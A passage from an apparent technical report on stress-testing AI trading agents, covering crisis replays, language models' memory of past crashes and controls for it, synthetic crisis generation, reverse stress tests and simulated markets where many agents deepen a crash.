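Higher trading volume can make the formula too optimistic. If volume doubles in the crisis, the same order is half as large a share of it, and the estimated impact falls from 60 to 42 basis points. But heavy trading doesn't guarantee that buyers are available. On May 6, 2010, outstanding orders to buy E-Mini futures fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000 just before the plunge, while bid-ask spreads stayed tight, according to Berman. Unless the evaluator has data on outstanding orders, calculating the order's share from calm-market volume is safer.

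### Halts, canceled trades and the short-selling ban

A realistic replay fills no orders while the exchange has halted trading. Three of the four market-wide halts in March 2020 came within minutes of the opening bell, when many backtests, including rta-bench-1, fill their orders. For those days, the evaluator should fill orders at a price from after trading resumed.

The 2010 data need a different correction. During the flash crash, some trades went through at a penny or at $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These prices came from "stub quotes", which market makers posted to meet their obligations and never expected to trade at. The exchanges later canceled trades at the most extreme prices, so a replay that uses the raw data could let an agent buy shares for a penny and count a profit that no real trader kept.

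Trading rules have also changed since the flash crash of May 2010. The SEC responded by approving pauses in trading when a stock moved 10% or more within five minutes, and exchanges later replaced these pauses with price bands. Replaying the crash under the rules of the time is more faithful to history, but the agent will trade under today's rules, so it makes sense to run both versions and report the difference in results.

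The 2008 short-selling ban is easier to reproduce. On September 19, the SEC (2008) announced an immediate ban on short sales of 799 financial companies' stocks. Traders could keep existing short positions but could not open new ones (Seward & Kissel, *SEC Issues Emergency Order Prohibiting Short Sales of Financial Companies’ Securities*, 2008). The list soon grew to nearly 1,000 stocks, and the ban lasted until October 8. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2009) found in *Shackling Short Sellers* that short selling in the large companies affected fell by about 77%.

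The replay should reject new short sales of those stocks on those dates. This can turn a cautious strategy into a risky one. Suppose an agent tries to buy $100,000 of one bank's stock and sell short $100,000 of another's, so that a general fall in bank stocks has little effect. If the exchange accepts the purchase but rejects the short sale, the agent is left with an unhedged bet on one bank during a banking crisis. The evaluator should check whether the agent responds by undoing the purchase.

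### Margin calls and unreliable data

An agent that borrows or trades futures must keep enough collateral in its account, and the requirement can rise just as the agent is losing money. Aquilina and colleagues report that Japan's securities clearing house raised the initial margin on long positions in stock indexes by 60% to 80% in August 2024.

Suppose an agent has $150,000 in its account and holds $1 million of index futures with a margin requirement of 10%. The index falls 12%, as TOPIX did on August 5. The agent loses $120,000 and has $30,000 left to support a position now worth $880,000. If the requirement stays at 10%, it can keep $300,000 of futures and has to sell 66% of the position. If the requirement rises to 17%, it can keep only about $176,000 and has to sell 80%. TOPIX recovered most of its losses by Friday, but the agent would have missed most of that gain because it had already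 sold most of its position. A replay that checks the margin only at the end of the week could leave out the forced sale.

The replay should cover everything the agent holds in the same account. Bitcoin and ether fell by up to 20% during the episode. Aquilina and colleagues take this as a sign that small investors sold unrelated assets to meet margin calls.

Prices can arrive late or be misleading. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were at least 5 to 20 seconds late for more than five minutes, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010). When a price falls 5% in five minutes, a quote that is 20 seconds old is about 0.3% too high on average. An error of that size could wipe out the profit of an agent that trades every minute, though it hardly matters to one that trades weekly.

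The VIX also became less reliable on August 5, 2024, when it briefly rose above 60 before the US market opened, part of its largest one-day spike on record. *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (2024) explains that the index uses quoted option prices and dealers had widened the gap between their buying and selling quotes. An agent with a rule to sell everything when the VIX passes 50 might have sold because of those quotes. The evaluator should therefore replay the values as they appeared at each moment, including those that later looked wrong.

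According to Berman, many professional trading firms reduced or stopped trading during the flash crash because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. An evaluator can test how an agent handles this by feeding it several minutes of late, missing or absurd prices and recording whether it keeps trading.

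## Testing language models on crises they may remember

A replay of March 2020 is a fair test only if the agent's training data doesn't reveal what happened next. The training data of a language model with a recent cutoff almost certainly covers that crash and the 2008 crisis. If the agent sells in late February 2020, it may be reacting to the prices or using what it learned in training about the outcome.

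The months after the training cutoff avoid this problem, but there are usually few of them. By the earlier estimate, a six-month window has a 95% chance of containing no crisis. The evaluator therefore has to choose between testing on a crisis the model may remember and testing on later months that probably contain no crisis.

### What models recall

The simplest check is to ask the model about the past without giving it any data. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For moves after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is not reliably different from zero.

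Scores for other models varied widely. On the 2022 moves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.24, and the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.06. An evaluator should therefore run the probe on the model the agent uses, and for the crisis in the replay.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found even stronger recall with a 2,000-question quiz about January 2022 to June 2023. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3 averaged 85% on questions about prices and 93% on questions about how stocks reacted to particular events. Full marks on a price question required an answer within 1% of the true price.

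The same team also trained two small models to memorize data about 30 large US stocks from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which was part of that data. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data from outside the training period, accuracy fell by about a fifth for both.

A model can remember a period without using that memory to trade. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna for 20-day forecasts from market data, adding the real names did not improve the forecasts. Wang warns that this may not hold for other tasks. A high recall score therefore shows only that memory could have influenced a backtest.

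### Why a drop after the cutoff is weak evidence

A common test compares an agent's results before and after the language model's training cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published agents, including FinMem and TradingAgents, on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021 and in the last two quarters of 2024. In the later period, their returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

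The experiment compared two periods with almost the same market return, 13.8% and 13.4%. But the later period included the carry-trade turmoil of August 2024, which could have lowered the agents' Sharpe ratios regardless of what they remembered. The stocks that led the market in 2021 may also have suited the agents better. Neither period included a crash like those of 2008 or 2020, so the experiment can't show how much memory helps in a crash.

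Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff can mislead even when the model cannot have memorized the answers. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because a model's knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate the effect of memory from that of outdated knowledge, however many questions the evaluator uses. A model with equal scores before and after its cutoff may still have benefited from memory.

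Separating the effect of memory from that of market changes requires a comparison from outside the backtest, such as a second model whose training data could not include the outcomes. Suppose an agent earns 20% before its model's training cutoff and 8% afterwards, a drop of 12 percentage points. The same agent, running on a model trained on no text about either period, earns 13% and 5%, a drop of 8 points. If changes in the market and in the models' knowledge affect both versions equally, memory accounts for the other 4 points of the first drop.

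Zhang and Stadie made this kind of comparison with a carefully matched model and found no significant inflation in any of the five models they tested. When they used a much weaker comparison model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated inflation for their main target was higher. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.5's scores jumped at its own cutoff, which suggests that memory does inflate some results.

Their work also suggests that crises are where memory helps most. They measure a forecast's error as the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from an honest estimate to the truth, then

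reduction in error = honest error × w × (2 − w)

Remembering the outcome can improve a language model's forecast more for a crisis than for an ordinary event. Suppose a careful forecaster in mid-February 2020 gives a 5% chance that the S&P 500 will fall 20% within a month. Once it does, the squared error is 0.95² = 0.90. If a model would otherwise give the same forecast, but remembering the crash moves it halfway to the truth, the error falls by three quarters, or 0.68. For an ordinary event that happens and that the model would have forecast at 60% without memory, the same shift reduces the error by only 0.12. Crises also receive heavy press coverage, so a model is more likely to remember them.

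Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by training two copies of a model on documents that differed only in whether they stated the outcomes. With 64 documents per question, training on the outcomes helped 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. But the formula overestimated the benefit on the hardest questions, so the crisis figure above is probably too high.

### Hiding names, dates and prices

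A blind run hides details that could help a model recognize the period. Wang's rta-bench-1 replaces tickers with aliases such as S01 and dates with day numbers, rescales prices to start at 100, and masks the names of companies, well-known people and products in headlines. Running the agent twice with the same random seed, once blind and once with real names, shows how much the names change its behavior.

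In 2020, GPT-5.6 Luna returned an average of 14.4% with names and 0.9% without them. A simpler explanation for this gap than memory is that familiar names made the model buy more stock. The runs with names held much more stock in both 2020 and 2022. In 2022 they lost an average of 9.7%, against 3.7% for the runs without names. A model using its memory of 2022 would have held less stock that year.

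Blind runs differ in how much they hide. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) presents BlindTrade, which replaces tickers and company names but includes the real date in its prompts. The prompts tell the model not to use anything it learned after that date, but *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites evidence that models can use future knowledge despite such instructions. If BlindTrade replayed March 2020, the date in the prompt would identify the crisis.

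Jeon and Lee did not compare masked runs with unmasked ones. They shuffled the system's scores among stocks, and its slight ability to rank the stocks disappeared. That shows the scores contained information, but the result would be the same if the system had remembered that information. Their final test covered 2025, and the data from 2020 were part of the system's training.

KTD-Fin, a benchmark for Chinese stocks, masks more information and also tests the masking. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs agents with real names and dates, with only names hidden, with only dates hidden, and with both hidden. The program also masks the results when an agent looks up data.

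Zhu and colleagues then gave 200 fully masked prompts to each of ten models and asked them to identify the stock and the date. Models had five guesses at the stock, and a date counted as correct if it was within seven trading days of the true one. No model got both right more than 1.5% of the time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the remaining leakage is negligible.

In a crisis replay, recognizing the date matters more than recognizing the stock, because an agent that recognizes March 2020 can sell everything without identifying any company. In KTD-Fin's test, the best model placed the date within seven trading days 16.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% for random guessing. The test's trading period starts in 2024, so it excludes the March 2020 crash, which is so unusual that it would probably be easier to recognize.

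Even with every name and date hidden, an agent could recognize the 2020 crash from a 34% fall in 23 trading days. Headlines about a virus and lockdowns would also identify the period, and a VIX close of 82.69 would identify the exact day. An evaluator could remove the headlines, hide the VIX and shrink the price moves, but the agent needs to be tested on those features. With these changes, it would face a milder crisis with less information.

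Before relying on a blind run, the evaluator can repeat KTD-Fin's identification test with prompts from the crisis. If the agent's model often identifies the right month, the evaluator needs to treat the blind run as a named one. The agent's written reasons are also worth searching for words such as "COVID", though an agent can recognize a crisis without mentioning it.

### Suppressing recall

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose a method called FinCAD that leaves names and dates visible but tries to reduce the influence of memory on the answer. A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. FinCAD calculates the scores twice, once with the financial data in the prompt and once with an instruction to recall what happened, and combines them:

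adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model scores "sell" at 2.0 and "buy" at 1.0 when it sees the data, which makes selling 73% likely if those are the only options. From memory alone, it scores "sell" at 2.5 and "buy" at 0.5. With α = 1, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the probability of selling drops to 50%.

FinCAD adjusts α for each stock and date. It asks the model to complete the phrase "After [date], [stock] stock went" and increases α when the model is more confident than usual for that stock. This is meant to target knowledge about a particular date without affecting general beliefs such as "Nvidia is a strong company".

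FinCAD had a large effect on some old backtests. Trading Nvidia from 2010 to 2020, an agent running on Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 without FinCAD and $237,000 with it. The agent's result in 2025, after the cutoff, did not change, because α was zero throughout that test and FinCAD therefore made no adjustment. The 2025 test therefore can't show whether FinCAD lowered the earlier return by removing memory, by damaging the agent's reasoning, or by both.

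A comparison of 11 models provides better evidence. With FinCAD, the average correlation between the models' rankings in 2010–2020 and in 2025 rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Hiding names reduced it to 0.55, and a stronger instruction not to use future knowledge reduced it to 0.48. With only 11 models and one later year, these differences are suggestive at best.

FinCAD could also correct by the wrong amount in a crisis. The phrase it asks the model to complete does not specify a time horizon. After February 19, 2020, most stocks fell over one month, but many rose over six. A model that has memorized both outcomes might seem unsure, and FinCAD would then correct too little. In the middle of a crash, the data and the model's memory may both favor selling, so subtracting the memory could weaken a decision that the data justify.

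The method requires the model's word scores, which many commercial services don't provide. Li, Wang and Ma tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Models that stop before the crisis

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before the crisis. Such a model can't recognize March 2020 from memory, as long as its training documents are dated correctly. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of models this way in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* and used them to predict next-day stock returns from news. They got a Sharpe ratio similar to that of leading models and concluded that knowing the future gave only a modest advantage.

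*DatedGPT* (2026) introduced twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and found a clearer advantage. A one-standard-deviation change in a model's signal was worth an extra 26.4 basis points of return when the model's training data covered the outcomes. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict, and neither result is specific to crises.

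A model's training cutoff determines which crises an evaluator can test it on. The *DatedGPT* models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2019 are suitable for the 2020 crisis, but even the earliest could have been trained on text about the 2008 crisis. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a model trained on text up to 1999, before both crises.

The main drawback is that a small dated model may be unable to follow a complex agent's instructions. Each *DatedGPT* model has 1.3 billion parameters, and in Wang's benchmark even Llama 3.2 3B, with more than twice as many, made at most 20 trades in a run. If a dated model can follow the instructions, the test shows how the agent's design works with that model, but the design may work very differently with the model the agent will use. Training a more capable dated model would cost far more, and each new cutoff needs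 another model.

### Changing the history

An evaluator can also keep the names and dates but change what happens. Li, Zeng and colleagues tried this on ten large US stocks. They removed or rewrote news events, replaced price histories and altered financial indicators, then checked whether the five agents' predictions changed. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

The team interprets this as reliance on memory. But an agent that always favors Nvidia would give the same answer, as would one with good reason to ignore a small change. The result shows that the agents gave too little weight to their data, but it doesn't show why.

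A more targeted version of this test for March 2020 would keep the real data through the end of February and then simulate a recovery. An agent that responds to the data should start buying back as conditions improve. If it instead keeps selling until March 23 and then buys, even though the altered prices no longer justify those trades, it is probably following its memory of the real crash. It helps if the agent recognizes the period in this test, because the evaluator wants to know whether recognition affects its trades.

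The altered data have to be consistent. If prices recover while headlines still report lockdowns and panic, an agent may sell because of the headlines. The test also can't measure how the agent would have done in the real crisis without remembering it. For that, the evaluator could use a wholly synthetic crisis, which has no outcome to remember.

### Crises after the cutoff

A live test removes the memory problem, because nobody has written about tomorrow's prices. But if crises are as rare as in that estimate, the test would have to run for about 100 months, or more than eight years, to have a 50% chance of including one. The developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then. A live test also can't be repeated, so two agents can be compared only if they ran at the same time.

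Replaying a recent crisis is faster. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a stated cutoff of January 2025, so the tariff crash of April 2025 should be new to it. Llama 3.2 3B, with a cutoff of December 2023, can also be tested on the crisis of August 2024. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 came after the cutoffs of all six models in Wang's study. An older model may be easier to test than the latest one because more crises came after its cutoff, which is an advantage when an agent doesn't need the latest model's abilities.

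These episodes were milder than 2008 or 2020, so they can't replace those crises. The evaluator also needs to turn off web search during the replay and confirm that the vendor has not updated the model with later data.

### JPMorgan's 20-year test

A long backtest can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, JPMorgan simulated agents over 20 years that included both 2008 and 2020. The agents beat a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, the best of them by 0.7 percentage points a year, but the bank warned against relying on the result.

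Almost all of those 20 years fall before the training cutoff of any leading model, and a lead of this size could come from remembering a single event. If the 60/40 portfolio returned 7% a year, an extra 0.7 points a year would leave an investor with about 14% more money after 20 years. An agent could gain a larger lead by cutting its stocks from 60% to 30% on September 12, 2008, and returning to 60% on November 20, after stocks had fallen 40%. If bonds stayed flat, it would then have 16% more money than the 60/40 portfolio.

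The lead could also be luck. If an agent's yearly return typically differs from the portfolio's by about 3 percentage points, the average difference over 20 years has a standard error of 0.67 points, almost as large as the lead. Picking the best of several agents makes a lucky result more likely.

To judge the test, an evaluator would need to know:

- which models the agents used, and their training cutoffs
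- whether the prompts included real dates, asset names, price levels or news
- how many agents and prompts the bank tried, and how much results varied between repeated runs
- what each agent held before, during and after the two crises
- how large the lead was without those crises and their recoveries, and after trading costs

The agents' holdings around the turning points would be especially informative. If several agents sold just before the collapse of Lehman Brothers and bought back near the low, there would be strong reason to suspect memory. If the lead built up gradually over ordinary years, memory of the two crises could not explain most of it, although the models may remember ordinary years too.

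### Which control to use

The right control depends on what the developer claims about the agent.

| Claim | Control | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys its limits and handles rejected orders in a crisis | Replay 2008 and 2020 with real names | Rule violations; memory matters little here |
| The agent does not depend on familiar company names | Paired blind and named runs | Similar trades and similar amounts of stock |
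| The agent's design works in a crisis its model has not read about | The same agent on a model with a cutoff before the crisis | Whether the dated model is capable enough to run the agent |
| The agent responds to data rather than to a remembered crisis | The real start of a crisis with a different ending | Trades that follow the altered data |
| One model handles crises better than another | A crisis after both models' cutoffs; FinCAD as a further check on older crises if word scores are available | The same ranking over repeated runs |
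| This agent, with its current model, can handle an unfamiliar crisis | A crisis after the cutoff, or a synthetic one | Losses within limits set before the test |

If the model's training data include 2020, none of these controls can fully support a developer's claim that an agent "would have made 15% in 2020". Evaluators can still use the replay to find failures, because an agent that loses badly in a crisis covered by its training data is unlikely to do better in a new one.

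## Building crises that have not happened

A synthetic crisis is an artificial market path built to contain a severe shock. A language model cannot have memorized the outcome, because the crisis never happened. The path can also combine features that no real crisis has shared, such as the speed of the March 2020 crash and the length of the 2007–2009 decline.

Past crises are too few to establish on their own how reliably an agent handles them. If an agent passes replays of all eight crises listed earlier, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, assuming the next crisis is a random draw from the same population. The next crisis may also come from a different population. *Stress testing* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors, accepts invented scenarios where historical data contain no severe crisis.

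### Applying a shock to today's portfolio

The simplest method is to apply the market moves of a past or invented crisis to the agent's current holdings. The evaluator multiplies each move by the portfolio's sensitivity to it and adds up the results.

US bank supervisors publish an invented crisis every year. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a global recession that starts when investors suddenly become less willing to take risks. Stocks fall 58% in three quarters, so an index that starts at 100 ends the three quarters at about 61, 51 and 42. The VIX peaks at 72. The yield on 10-year Treasury bonds falls by 1.8 percentage points, and the extra yield on medium-grade (BBB) corporate bonds rises from 1 to 5.7 percentage points.

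Suppose an agent holds 60% stocks and 40% in a Treasury fund that gains about 8% for each point that yields fall. In a stock crash where yields fell by about 2 points, it would lose about 35% of the account on stocks and gain 6% on bonds, a total loss of 29%. If yields rose by 2 points instead, as they might in a crisis that began with inflation, the total loss would be 41%.

Someone who invents a shock to one market therefore has to decide what happens in the others. Sparviero and Viola (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, fill in the other markets from past relationships. In the version that assumes normal distributions, the most likely return of another asset is

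its average return + (covariance with the shocked asset / variance of the shocked asset) × (shock − average return of the shocked asset)

One test of the approach used five years of data and a scenario in which European government bonds fell 11% over 58 trading days, modeled on August to October 2022. In the median result, European stocks rose 12% and US stocks rose 11%, because of how bonds and stocks had moved relative to each other in the data. In the real episode, the S&P 500 fell to its low for the year.

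Spreading the shock evenly over the window adds to the problem. A 30% fall over 63 days becomes a fall of 0.56% a day, which is ordinary for a single day. The relationships between markets may be quite different on such days than in a crash.

The method takes minutes and can reveal an obviously dangerous portfolio. But it holds the portfolio fixed, so it doesn't test any of the agent's decisions. Testing those requires a daily path for the agent to trade through.

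### Resampling blocks of history

An evaluator can build such a path by cutting real history into blocks of consecutive days, drawing blocks at random and joining them. If the evaluator draws crisis blocks more often, most paths will contain a crisis.

For example, suppose about eight years of data make 100 blocks of 20 trading days, and three of them are crisis blocks. A path of six blocks covers about half a year. If all blocks have equal weight, the path has a 17% chance of containing a crisis block. If each crisis block gets ten times the weight of a calm one, the chance of drawing a crisis block each time rises from 3% to 30 / (30 + 97) = 24%. About 80% of paths then contain at least one, and 43% contain two or more. Two crisis blocks in a row can produce a deeper fall than any in the data. If the worst block lost 20%, drawing it twice in a row gives a loss of 36%.

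The weights exaggerate how often crises happen, so the plain average return over these paths is not a forecast. To estimate long-run results, the evaluator has to reverse the weighting. In this example, that means counting a path with exactly one crisis block 0.42 times and a path with two 0.04 times.

The blocks must stay intact because a crisis depends on the order of its days. Five falls of 4% followed by five rises of 4% produce a maximum drawdown of 18.5%. If the same falls and rises alternate, the maximum drawdown is only 4.6%, although the final value is the same. Shuffling single days also breaks up turbulent stretches, so an agent that reacts to trends or recent volatility would have almost nothing to react to. The data for all assets, and for indicators such as the VIX, must come from the same dates, or the correlations between them disappear too.

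Joins between blocks cause other errors. The VIX may jump from 14 to 60 overnight at a join, with nothing in the simulated market to explain it, and 20-day blocks can't preserve a trend that a 200-day average would detect. Resampling also never produces a day worse than the worst one in the data. When Sparviero and Viola resampled individual days that resembled their chosen shock, the procedure kept drawing the same few observations, and the paths varied too little. A thousand paths built from three crisis blocks still contain information about only three crises.

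### Fat tails and jumps

A statistical model can produce days that never happened. Normally distributed returns are a poor choice, since they make a fall of five standard deviations a one-in-3.5-million event. Under a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, such a fall happens about once in 950 trading days, or roughly every four years. A jump model gets large moves in another way. It adds an occasional sudden shock to ordinary returns:

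return = average + volatility × noise + jump, where the jump is usually zero

The evaluator chooses how often jumps occur and how large they are. Neither model makes bad days cluster unless the evaluator adds this, for example by having the model switch between calm and crisis regimes. The evaluator can't estimate the crisis settings from a calm sample, so must choose them by judgment.

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, used models of this kind to generate 120 synthetic markets. They differed in volatility, trend direction, and type of shock (normal, Student-t, jumps, or Student-t with jumps). The agent in this test followed fixed rules and was not an LLM, despite the paper's title. It traded on momentum and on economic and news signals, with a cap on each position. Xue compared it with buying and holding the same assets in equal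 amounts, under the same trading costs and delays.

| Markets | Average return advantage | 95% confidence interval | Average reduction in maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 15.3 points | 12.2 to 18.4 | 24.3 points |
| 30 with crisis volatility | 4.9 points | −4.6 to 14.4 | 19.9 points |

In crisis markets, the return advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), but the drawdown was smaller in 28 of the 30 markets. The test doesn't show that the return advantage was zero, because with results this variable, it would take about 113 crisis markets for an average advantage of 4.9 points to reach significance.

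The cap on positions explains little of the smaller drawdown. Across all 120 markets, removing the risk controls raised the return by 4.5 points and deepened the drawdown by only 1.5 points. Most of the protection probably came from the trading signals, which were unusually good in these artificial markets. In Xue's standard synthetic test, the agent had a Sharpe ratio of 7.7, and momentum alone earned nearly all of its return.

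On five years of real prices for the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether, the agent's Sharpe ratio was 0.51, below the 0.63 from holding the assets, but its maximum drawdown was much smaller, at 37% against 63%. The evidence for lower drawdowns is stronger than the evidence for higher returns, although holding less in risky assets would also reduce drawdowns. Comparing the agent with a portfolio that always holds the agent's average amount of cash would show how much its timing added.

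### Generative models

In a generative model, a neural network learns from market data how to turn random numbers into new price histories, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a distribution. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) uses a generator that takes recent market data, economic data and random noise as inputs. The generator is designed to preserve correlations over time, between assets, between features of the same asset, and between those features and the economy.

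*TradeFM* (2026) simulates individual orders and offers the synthetic data for backtesting. Its order sizes and the times between orders closely match real data. But ordinary trading dominates both distributions, so a generator could match them without ever producing a realistic crash.

*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) shows that a generator can miss extreme losses even when it has the correct distribution for each source of loss. Using a model of losses in a reinsurance network, Deo tested a generator that linked the sources with a Gaussian copula, a standard formula in which extreme events rarely coincide. The test counted total losses above a level that only one draw in 1,000 should exceed. A correct generator would produce about 100 such losses in 100,000 draws, but the Gaussian one produced none.

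Deo's alternative stretches the observed data, with the largest losses stretched most. Each loss z becomes

z × s^k, where k = log(1 + z) / log(1 + the largest loss in the same observation)

With s = 1.5, losses of 8, 3 and 0.5 become 12, 3.9 and 0.54. The source that dominated the original loss still dominates the more severe one. Deo picks the smallest s that puts about 50 stretched observations above the target loss. In the tests, this reproduced the true distribution of extreme losses well. The method assumes that the same combinations of risks drive moderate and extreme losses. It produces single scenarios rather than daily paths, so the evaluator would need to add the timing of the losses.

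### Markets that react to the agent

All the methods so far assume that the agent's trades do not affect prices. That is reasonable for one small account trading a large stock, but not for a large fund or for thousands of agents running on the same model. A simulated market calculates prices from the orders of both the agent and artificial traders.

*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates an order book in which a large sale hits the market at a set time. The evaluator can switch on lasting price impact, then the withdrawal of market makers, then forced sales by a trader who has borrowed. Every run can use the same random inputs, so running the market with and without the agent's orders would isolate their effect.

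This control makes the simulated crises less realistic. Market makers in CrashGym never cut the number of shares they offer to trade by more than three quarters, whereas buy orders for E-Mini futures fell by about 99% on the day of the 2010 flash crash. Adding more detail does not always help. Lu and colleagues tested whether language models chose better market rescue measures after experimenting in a copy of the market. They did not establish that letting traders' strategies evolve in that copy worked better than keeping the mix of strategies fixed.

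Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated what happens when many language-model agents trade the same stock. Their framework, FARSIGHT, includes a market that runs for one hour in one-second steps:

price change = impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

The stock is always worth $100. Value traders buy when the price is below that and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares per second for each dollar of difference. Each share sold initially lowers the price by $0.0004, and this impact rises up to fivefold when the last minute has been volatile.

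Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides every four minutes, a delay that Wang and Saxena measured in the published system TradingAgents. They showed three language models 108 market situations, three times each, and recorded how often the models bought, sold or held. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its position was already losing money. The simulated agents then bought, sold or held at those rates.

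Wang and Saxena calibrated the crash to the one in 2010. A seller outside the group of agents sold 220,000 shares over five minutes. This sale alone pushed the price down 9.2%, and the price recovered within minutes. When 400 agents followed DeepSeek's pattern, the price fell by an average of 17.3% over 50 runs, and the agents' investors ended the hour 6.9% behind someone who held the stock. Gemini 3.5 Flash's pattern deepened the fall only to 10.8%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's had no effect because Luna did not trade on price changes alone.

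| Setting, with DeepSeek's pattern | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Half the demand from value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice the demand from value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Agents decide at different intervals (1 to 10 minutes) | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Agents split among the three models | 9.2% | 12.8% |
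| Exchange pauses trading after sharp moves | 9.2% | 12.9% |

The agents made the crash worse in every setting, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares, more than half as many as the outside seller sold, and Wang and Saxena describe the stock as roughly a thinly traded one. Matching the depth and speed of the 2010 crash does not confirm the simulation's settings, because other combinations of impact and demand could produce the same fall. The stock's true value also never changes, so there is always a reason for the price to recover, whereas a simulation of 2008 would need the true value to fall.

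### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable loss and searches for the mildest shock that causes it. Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, define that shock as the most likely set of market moves, given that the loss exceeds a chosen limit. Where no formula is available, an evaluator can simulate many scenarios and look for the most plausible ones in which the loss exceeds the limit, as *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes.

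For a fixed portfolio with normally distributed returns and an average return of zero, the calculation is short:

fall in an asset = loss limit × (its covariance with the portfolio / variance of the portfolio)

Suppose an agent borrows to hold $1 of stocks and $1.50 of bonds for each dollar in the account. Monthly volatility is 4.5% for stocks and 2% for bonds, and the loss limit is 20%.

| Correlation between stocks and bonds | Fall in stocks | Fall in bonds | Severity of the portfolio loss |
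|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 15.3% | 3.1% | 4.3 standard deviations |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 4.9% | 3.1 standard deviations |

The same loss becomes far more likely if stocks and bonds start falling together. An evaluator who estimated their correlation from a calm period would miss this weakness.

If the agent trades during the shock, the evaluator has to run it on each path in the search. The evaluator can vary the depth and speed of the fall, the size of rebounds and the cost of trading, and then search more finely around the mildest scenario in which the agent fails.

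The worst price path for a trading agent may be a series of smaller falls and recoveries rather than a crash. For example, a rule might sell everything after a 10% fall from a peak and buy back once the price has risen 10% from its low. In a steady 50% crash, it loses 10% and then waits in cash. If the market instead falls 10% three times, with a 10% rise after each of the first two falls, the rule loses 27% before trading costs, although the market is never more than 12% below its starting level.

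### Checking that a synthetic crisis is realistic

A synthetic crisis should reproduce whichever features of real crises could change the agent's result. Not every crisis has all of these features, but leaving out a feature should be a deliberate choice.

| Feature | Real example | Likely error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulent days cluster | Four market-wide halts in eight sessions in March 2020 | Losses end before the agent has to respond |
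| Volatility rises as prices fall | VIX from 14 to 83 in about a month in 2020 | Risk limits based on volatility go untested |
| Assets fall together | Three cryptocurrencies had their worst hour at the same time on October 10, 2025 | Diversification looks too effective |
| Trading gets harder | Buy orders for E-Mini futures down about 99% on May 6, 2010 | Selling looks too cheap |
| Sharp rebounds | S&P 500 up 9.5% on April 9, 2025 | Short selling looks too safe |

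Standard checks compare the synthetic data with the real data used to build the generator. *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data* (2025) suggests comparing variance, value-at-risk (the loss exceeded only on, say, the worst 1% of days) and conditional value-at-risk (the average loss on those days). A generator trained on calm data can pass all three checks against that same data. It would then produce thousands of calm years, and a backtest on them would still leave out crises while appearing to use a much larger sample.

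A better check is to hold out a crisis. The evaluator could train the generator on data up to 2019 and see whether it ever produces a month like March 2020. A generator could pass this test. According to the Stanford research institute SIEPR, a model trained on 14 years of investors' holdings, ending in 2019, accurately predicted how investors traded in the 2020 crash. But those 14 years would include the 2008 crisis, so the result doesn't show that calm data are enough.

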